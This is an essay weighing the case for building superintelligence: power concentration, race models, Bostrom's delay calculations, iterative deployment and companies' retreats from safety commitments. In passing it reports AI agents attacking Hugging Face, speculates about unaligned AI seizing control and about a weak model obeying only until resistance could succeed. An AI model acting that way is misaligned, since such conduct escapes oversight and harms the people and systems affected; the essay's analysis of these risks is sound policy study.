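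The obvious obstacle to a company seizing power is its own government, which has an army and can see a rival growing. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 of those percentage points. Most of the rest involve a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who teams up with a leading company. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model built on other gut estimates, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The reasoning for ranking heads of government above company leaders is stronger, because a president already commands the forces that a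 chief executive would have to defeat. One reader of Cotra's essay similarly expected governments to nationalise the companies partly or fully before any company could overpower them.

Power could also concentrate without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that reason weakens, and a leader who tries to keep people involved may lose out to one who doesn't. Amodei raises the same concern about democracy, which he thinks depends partly on the economy needing the whole population. This gradual shift is harder to prevent than a coup because no single step looks like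 a seizure of power.

Solving alignment would not prevent any of this, if alignment means that AI does what its developer or owner wants. It could even make matters worse, since a would-be dictator can do much more with an AI army that reliably obeys. If the AI were unaligned, an attempt to seize power with it might hand control to the machines, because the would-be dictator would have to trust it with weapons and policing and could hardly use people to check on it.

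Cotra suggests training models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would verify both. These measures would help against a rogue chief executive, but less against a government that could change the law first, which is a serious weakness if heads of government are the larger risk.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone predicting a catastrophe still has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why elections, courts and rivals fail to correct it. In the sudden version, they fail because the leader's AI outmatches them all. That requires feedback strong enough to turn a lead of months into an unbeatable one, which the 2026 evidence does not yet establish.

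### Wide access and narrow access

OpenAI proposes to counter concentrated power by distributing AI widely. In *Our principles*, Altman promises to resist the consolidation of power in a few hands and sets the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

But using a system does not give people control over it. A company with a billion subscribers can still raise the price, change how the model behaves or keep a stronger model for itself. Altman seems to recognise this, because he adds that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not only by AI companies. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it did not know how to design such a process, and the 2026 principles do not describe one. Letting people download a model's weights would give them real control, but they could then remove its safeguards.

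Wide access also gives the technology to people who might misuse it. Altman's remedy is resilience, meaning defences across society. He wants medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and he wants AI used quickly to fix flaws in widely used software before attackers exploit them. He concedes that OpenAI may at times have to restrict its users' freedom somewhat to increase resilience.

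Limiting access to a small group would mean fewer people could misuse the system, but it would give that group more power over everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither broad nor narrow access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the decision-makers to account.

Reducing one of these dangers does not always increase the other. A classifier that blocks help with pathogens makes misuse harder and barely affects the balance of power, because very few people need that help to defend their interests. Skill at breaking into computers is a harder case, because it could protect a small newspaper from a hostile government or help a gang rob a hospital. Whoever decides who gets it is also deciding who will be safe. Another of Cotra's proposals would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which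 would stop them from hoarding the best AI but would also let others buy, and possibly misuse, each new ability sooner.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarises a report by The Information on a briefing for OpenAI's staff. In one of the outcomes Altman described, a single company with self-improving AI gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. The other two were an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy and a joint project among the leading developers. Altman called the first outcome terrible and reportedly favoured the inspectorate. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

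### The argument for taking part

Someone who thinks a technology could kill millions or end democracy needs a good reason to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given broadly the same one, which comes to this:

1. If one company declines to build superintelligence, others will build it anyway.
2. Those others would include careless companies or authoritarian states.
3. The danger depends heavily on who builds it and how.
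4. A careful company at the front can make its own systems safer and raise its rivals' standards.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up the field.
6. This company is careful enough.
7. Therefore this company should build at the front.

The claim that others will build superintelligence comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which also cites the great benefits the company expects. OpenAI calls stopping its development "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the rewards are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers keeps rising. Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

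Most of the other premises come from Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the builders' choices change the odds. In his strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes its rivals to adopt it. He stresses that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, so his case depends on who leads as well as on setting an example.

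People use this form of argument outside AI too. For example, a chemist might take a job at a poison-gas factory because a more enthusiastic chemist would otherwise fill it. The reasoning can be sound, but only if someone else would take the job, would be worse, and would do more harm than the extra gas a talented chemist helps produce.

### Will somebody build it anyway?

Almost anything possible may happen given enough time, so calling superintelligence "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds. *On Inevitability* describes how people slide from the plausible claim that machines will eventually surpass humans to the conclusion that someone should build superintelligence now. For a company deciding whether to take part, the important question is how much sooner superintelligence would arrive if it did. Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce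 the risk, so a delay would be valuable even if superintelligence still arrived.

History offers more hope for restraint than developers suggest. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) finds a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought their development was inevitable. Such cases are easy to overlook because a technology that nobody built leaves little evidence. They show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where the commercial rewards are exceptionally large and many companies already know most of the method.

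Amodei's position has shifted. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he saw room for a slight slowdown if democracies denied their rivals chips. By November he was convinced that developers had to slow down enough to get through the next stage safely, but he still thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. OpenAI's 2023 post has a similar tension. It calls superintelligence very hard to stop but suggests that the leading projects could agree to limit its growth each year, which would give them some control over the technology.

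Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside bodies to impose restraint. That suggests a narrower and more believable premise, that one company cannot stop superintelligence alone, which leaves open whether all of them together could.

Whether AI companies can hold back from racing depends partly on what each would gain by it. AI Impacts points out that the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't prove that speed is in each one's self-interest. Suppose two companies can each race or be careful. If both are careful, each gains 10. If both race, each gains 5. If only one races, it gains 8, because the danger reduces its gain, and the careful one gains 3. Racing is then the better choice only for a company that thinks its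 rival is more likely than not to race, so a believable promise to be careful would be enough to prevent it. If the lone racer gained 12 instead, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the companies would need someone to enforce restraint.

Repeating that a race is inevitable could help cause one, because it persuades each company that the others will not hold back. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises this story for making the builders of superintelligence look like the only people who can protect everyone from it.

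### Who would lead instead?

An authoritarian state is the strongest candidate for a worse leader in AI development. Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race with China's Communist Party. Amodei describes such a lead as a buffer that democracies could use to build more carefully. With a two-year lead, for example, American developers could spend an extra year on safety and still finish first.

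A developer's lead helps with safety only if the developer is willing to risk losing it by slowing down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in which everyone places enormous value on finishing first would leave less time for alignment and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It also warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

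The case against authoritarian leadership in AI also shows, at most, that some democratic country should be ahead. It does not explain why that country needs several developers racing one another, or why any particular company should be among them. To justify taking part, a company has to compare itself with its domestic rivals, and Amodei thinks laws could manage competition among them.

### Does joining the race speed it up?

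Amodei concedes that the main difficulty with the race to the top is that it works best for the leading company, which has more influence in raising other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A stronger model gives customers reason to expect more, investors reason to spend more and rivals a target to beat. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, has made many mistakes, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

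Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much a careful company's good influence lowers the risk of catastrophe, and how much the company raises that risk by shortening the time available for safety research. Nobody has measured either. Suppose the risk would be 20% without the company, and its good influence alone would reduce that to 14%. If the lost research time then raises the risk by more than about 43% in relative terms, which brings it back above 20%, the world is worse off than if the company had never existed. If the company had half as much good influence, reducing the risk only to 17%, a relative increase of more than about 18% would be enough.

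Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is getting a bad deal because it is encouraging rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to better standards, and even its own standards are woefully inadequate. He also cites Amodei's point, made in a footnote, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. That weakens the case for trying to be first, because a company in second place could keep some of its influence while pushing the field less hard.

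Amodei could reply that the capital and researchers would have gone elsewhere, and some surely would have. But the argument also leads to more developers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to build AI safely, and Sutskever later left it to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Each newcomer can truthfully say that the race was already under way, but each also adds to the competition that the next can point to.

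### Do good practices spread?

Amodei's evidence comes partly from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. This is plausible, since companies compete for scarce skilled researchers. But the account supports Amodei's own strategy, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice influenced them.

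Amodei reports that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. Some also use classifiers to guard against biological weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that other developers have since adopted policy positions Anthropic held for years. It is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced these changes, because companies facing the same dangers, customers and lawmakers might have made similar choices independently.

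The classifiers also show how a practice can stop spreading. Some companies have never adopted them, and Amodei worries that those that have could remove them to save money. If each company's classifier costs it 5% and the whole public benefits, every company has an incentive to leave the expense to the others. Practices that attract staff or customers should spread more easily than those that only cost money, and slowing down is among the most expensive practices.

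Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are a more recent test. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and Amodei notes that the White House accord on super intelligence later recommended similar steps across the industry. But a measure can lose most of its force when it moves from one company to an industry-wide document. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that the accord is only "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone.

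Some dangers also depend on the least careful company rather than the average. If four of five companies refuse to help with a biological weapon, an attacker can go to the fifth. Raising the standards of the other four would make little difference, so a race to the top has to reach even the company that cares least about its reputation. Amodei acknowledges that the worst companies can endanger everyone however good the best ones are, and he looks to legislation to deal with them.

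### Who counts as the careful one?

Every developer has reason to think well of its own caution. Its staff see the tests they ran and the dangerous release they postponed, but much less of what happens at other companies. They probably also joined because they already believed in its approach. Financial incentives add to this bias. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) observes that these private companies have an incentive to beat their competitors, and that fierce competition can distort how they value responsible development. Quartz called Amodei's January essay partly a positioning statement, since it warned of a gold rush while presenting Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly.

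A company's self-interest makes it a poor judge of its own case, though that doesn't make the warning false. Actions that could hurt the company, such as running a classifier that cuts into profits or letting an evaluator publish unwelcome findings, give outsiders better evidence than essays or statements of values. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

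Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This fits the rest of his argument, because if nobody could build superintelligence safely, a careful builder would have no safer version to offer. But he does not say what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, and the people judging that evidence would have a large financial interest in continuing.

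The condition also leaves out the case that may matter most, in which developers could build superintelligence safely if they had enough time, but not at the pace their competitors set. Under the argument for taking part, a company in that case should continue as long as it is more careful than its rivals, and several companies could each believe that they are.

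## The cost of delay and the case for early release

Delaying superintelligence might make it safer, but people who could have benefited from it would go without in the meantime, and some of them would die. This gives even a developer with no rivals a reason to move quickly. OpenAI argues that releasing AI early makes it safer, because developers and society learn from its use.

### What a year of delay would cost

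In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that biomedicine will probably bring AI's largest humanitarian benefits. He expects very fast economic growth and better drugs, including some for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom describes the central idea of Amodei's earlier *Machines of Loving Grace* as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. In 2025 OpenAI predicted that AI would speed up drug development and materials science.

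If Amodei is right that AI could bring ten years of medical progress in one, a one-year delay would leave medicine about nine years behind where it would otherwise have been, because the world would make only ordinary progress that year. If AI raised economic growth from 3% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 6% smaller for as long as the faster growth lasted. The loss would be smaller if the benefits spread slowly. OpenAI expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" over the next few years, even with much better tools.

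Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators. If AI arrived in 2030 and its first drugs in 2038, a year's delay in AI would still push the drugs to 2039, too late for people who died in between. But cutting two years from the approval process would get the drugs to patients as early as building the AI two years sooner, without adding to the risk from AI. Amodei proposes reforms of this kind, such as accepting computer models in place of some animal tests.

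### If future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what they offer. An existential catastrophe, which would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, could waste nearly all of it. If the resources last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, while lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves a hundredth, as much as ten million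 years of delay would lose. Bostrom himself puts the equivalent delay at over 10 million years.

The calculation gives people who might never exist the same weight as people who do. On a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because of what it does to actual people, and failing to create happy people harms nobody. The 2003 paper already noted that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrived.

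### If only people alive today count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.7% of the world's population.

Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths but might kill everyone when it was launched. Waiting a year would then save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of universal death by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If a year of safety research removed a fifth of the risk, waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk started above about 3.4%. A 10% risk, for example, would fall by two points, but a 1% risk would fall by only 0.2.

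The 0.7 figure is sensitive to the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption changed | Fall in risk that would justify a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None, with a small starting risk | 0.7 |
| The starting risk is 50%, so half of those who die waiting would have died anyway | 0.35 |
| Superintelligence would prevent only half of deaths | 0.35 |
| The catastrophe would kill half of humanity | 1.4 |
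| Each prevented death adds 10 years of life, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.18 |
| Future people count, as in *Astronomical Waste* | 0.0000001 |

For people now alive, the case for speed therefore depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to their lives. Most people who die in a given year are old, and ten more years for each of them is a smaller gain than the 40 years an average person would lose in a catastrophe. Bostrom assumes a much larger gain, an average of about 1,400 more years, because he thinks rejuvenation medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

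His first model compares launching now with never launching. If x is the chance that everyone dies at launch, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The model leaves out the option of waiting and people's dislike of gambling with their lives, so neither figure means that such a risk is acceptable.

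The second model allows waiting. The best delay, in years, is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes. If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best. The formula gives these delays:

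| Risk today | g = 1% | g = 5% | g = 20% | g = 50% | g = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | None | None | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety research progresses fairly slowly. If the research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it barely helps, waiting for it achieves little.

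This model probably overstates the harm of waiting. In it, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so the average remaining life is 40 years. Deaths actually fall mostly on the old, and only about 0.7% of people die in a year. With 0.7% in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk and 20% yearly progress rises from 3.2 years to about nine, and for a 50% risk from 7.3 years to about 13. Those figures are somewhat too high because people now alive would age during the wait, but they weaken Bostrom's conclusion that the best delay is usually under ten years. In the preface to the paper's online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

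Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, as does aversion to risk, since few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Expecting a much better life after launch shortens the best delay. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

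Bostrom's most useful refinement is his recommendation to move quickly to AGI and then pause before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners. Afterwards they can test the real system and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. The pause could be shorter if the system kept passing safety tests and longer if it kept failing. A company that followed this advice would stop just when it had the most to gain by continuing. Bostrom concedes that the leading developers are only months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone.

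### Whose risk is it to take?

In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. A patient can refuse an operation, but with superintelligence a planner would decide for everyone. People also want things that a count of healthy years doesn't measure, such as happy children and a world that continues after their own deaths. Haggstrom thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes the risk.

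Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, and was working out one part of a more complicated ethics. He also said that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people who may live thousands of years from now. This is a fair defence of a philosophical exercise, and he says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Kulveit predicted that people would loosely quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a pause near the end might make sense.

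Other readers questioned the list of outcomes. One pointed out that superintelligence could lead to something worse than death, for example if a few people controlled it and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. A very long life would make such an outcome worse. Bostrom's models leave out this possibility because they give life after a successful launch a positive value.

Another reader complained that Bostrom treats other routes to longer life as a side case. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, and suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That weakens the case for haste considerably, because if expert-level systems can find most of the cures, delaying superintelligence would cause only the deaths that those systems could not prevent.

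Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might therefore lead such actors to launch sooner, which could cancel some of their benefit.

### Learning from release

OpenAI releases successive models and learns from their use, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Release can reveal faults that testing misses. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, testers who run 10,000 have about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with ten million a day will produce it about ten times daily. Release also gives schools, legislatures and security teams practice with a system, since they cannot easily prepare for one they have never used.

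The policy's history goes back to GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model and released a smaller version, worried that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Decoder). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that many academic researchers thought the worry overblown or disingenuous, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model months later.

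By 2023 OpenAI had a general argument for gradual release. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations and let people decide what they want while the stakes are relatively low. It also says that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but it doesn't specify a threshold.

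OpenAI's 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* goes further, saying that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" if progress is continuous. If AGI arrived in one sudden leap, developers could only practice for it by treating each weaker system with more caution than it seemed to need. OpenAI says it took that approach with GPT-2 and now expects a series of steadily more useful systems.

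Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and disputes this account. Nolan quotes him as saying that the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He says none of it assumed a sudden leap. He also worries that if a company remembers its past caution as a mistake, staff who want to delay the next model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

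In 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He thereby concedes much of Brundage's point about the history. His claim that the worry was misplaced is less convincing, because a harmless outcome doesn't show that caution was wrong at the time. Altman also says that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it goes further.

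OpenAI's best evidence for the policy comes from a very small release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff found failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from what it had learned, and restored limited access. Starting small made the faults easier to contain. This supports releasing a model in stages, which is different from releasing it widely as soon as it is ready.

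### A company with nothing to release

Safe Superintelligence originally planned the opposite, with a safe superintelligence as its only product. According to 机器之心's Chinese report *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the company wanted to "scale in peace" without frequent launches or competing on benchmarks.

The plan had advantages, because a company without customers has less reason to rush out a half-tested model and gives its rivals no new product to match. But it gets no outside evidence about its model's faults, and the public gets no practice before the most capable system arrives. Outsiders also had little to judge the company by. 机器之心 reports that for two years the company published no research and that its website had little more than a mission statement and job openings.

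Investors were willing to wait, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that the company would be able to use Nvidia's new computing system. By late August, SSI had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

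Sutskever had already softened the plan by November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on deploying AI gradually and in advance. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that the company planned to release its first model that month. Globes' Hebrew edition described a forthcoming product meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. That sounds like a step towards superintelligence, so by then the company seemed ready to release a product before reaching it.

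### Where learning from release stops working

Iterative deployment works only if each model is a good guide to the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that it works best when releases are frequent and changes between them are small, and he doubted that this described OpenAI's systems. Some faults may also appear only in more capable models. A weak model may obey only because resistance would fail, and even a billion harmless conversations would not reveal that. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

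People also have to survive a mistake to learn from it. A company can correct a chatbot that invents a refund policy, but it cannot recall a pathogen that somebody has made with a model's help, or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. For very risky models, OpenAI proposes testing them in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies that the models develop. Those measures would reduce the danger, but the public would learn less about the models.

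Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. Staff can find faults in them, as OpenAI's did, but society cannot adapt to systems it has never used. If AI speeds up AI research, some of its most important effects will begin inside the company before any release. A model used only internally can still affect people outside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Releasing an AI system can also push rivals to move faster, and better testing cannot prevent this. OpenAI's 2023 statement lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

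### Does delay store up a larger jump?

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. In one, AI development stops while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can suddenly build much more powerful systems, and the world has had no chance to get used to the ones in between.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Genewein and colleagues' growth estimates can be used to calculate the jump after a two-year ban on large training runs. If computing power kept getting cheaper but nothing else changed, the same budget would buy 2.25 times as much of it at the end of the ban. If algorithms also improved at their usual pace, effective compute would be about 20 times its starting level. If companies kept increasing their spending on chips as well, it would be about 127 times.

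The highest figure is unlikely, since companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use, and the ban would stop some of the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. Even a 127-fold jump would only bring AI to where it would have been without the ban, and safety researchers would have had two more years to work on existing models. Governments could also lift the ban gradually. Five increases of up to threefold each would cover the whole rise and allow time to study the models after each one, but companies would press for faster steps.

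The same argument counts against secrecy. Even without a pause in development, a company that withholds its stronger models leaves everyone else facing a larger jump in capability when it releases them. Moving "swift to harbor" would also shorten the time people have with weaker systems. A steady slowdown of the kind Amodei now favours would avoid much of this problem, because developers could keep releasing stronger models in smaller steps.

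## What competition does to safety promises

A company that takes extra time over safety risks losing customers and part of its lead, while its rivals lose nothing. Every developer therefore has reason to promise caution and then deliver less than it promised. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened or dropped safety commitments, but both had also stopped work they badly wanted to finish.

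### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains the pressure with a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

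A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The larger µ is, the more skill counts. If µ is 10, skill can add up to ten points, while dropping every precaution adds only one. If µ is 0.1, skill can add at most 0.1 points, so the most reckless team will almost always win.

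Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, µ is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start at total safety (s = 1), with an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains about 0.0067. But the cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster to the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have a reason to cut safety. They stop at s = 0.75, where a win is worth only 0.75 and the gain from a further cut would equal the loss. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 25%. With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

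The answer changes if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is ∆/e, where ∆ (delta) is its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.3. If it chose 0.4, the runner-up could overtake it by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to letting the leader win.

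The model gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams instead of two | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, µ doubled to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because a weak team that takes risks with safety is less likely to win.

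The surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about capability, even their own. A team has a reason to take more risks with safety if it knows that it is behind, or that it is ahead but a rival is close. Developers in 2026 know a good deal about one another, since they publish benchmark results and can buy one another's products.

Secrecy is not the obvious remedy, though, because teams in the model can learn about capability but not about precautions, and they cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, joint projects and agreements could free teams from the pressure to cut precautions, and note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. A company that could confirm its rival was running its safeguards would have less reason to drop its own.

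The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, there is one race and only its winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no developer had won such a race. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. Some precautions improve the product, because few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

### Computing power for alignment

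OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a planned four years, and reportedly never gave it the promised share of computing power. The company said it was moving the work into its other research groups. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, accused the company of ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

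Competition is a plausible explanation, since chips running alignment experiments cannot train or serve the next product at the same time. Conflict within the company is another. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and both he and Leike left in the month the team closed. Leike then went to Anthropic, a competitor. The company did not publish an account of how it carried out the pledge, so outsiders had to rely on what staff told reporters.

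### The mission statement

American nonprofits describe their mission in their yearly tax returns, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces OpenAI's wording through these returns. In 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In 2022, it added the word "safely" to its aim of building AI that benefits humanity. In its 2024 return, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety.

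Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return. But the wordings given in the article include it only in 2022 and 2023, although older versions mentioned safe AI. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal", and it still refers to safety elsewhere. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the change, replied that it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety if their missions don't mention it.

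OpenAI also deleted another phrase at the same time, one more relevant to competition. Every earlier version of the mission statement had described the organisation as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In late 2024 OpenAI took $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured as a more conventional company. An organisation with investors to satisfy has more to lose when a rival releases a better product. Still, a mission statement is weak evidence about conduct. OpenAI's first pauses in training came after it had removed the word.

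### Frameworks that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. It is a more specific promise than a mission. Two leading developers have made parts of their frameworks depend on what competitors do.

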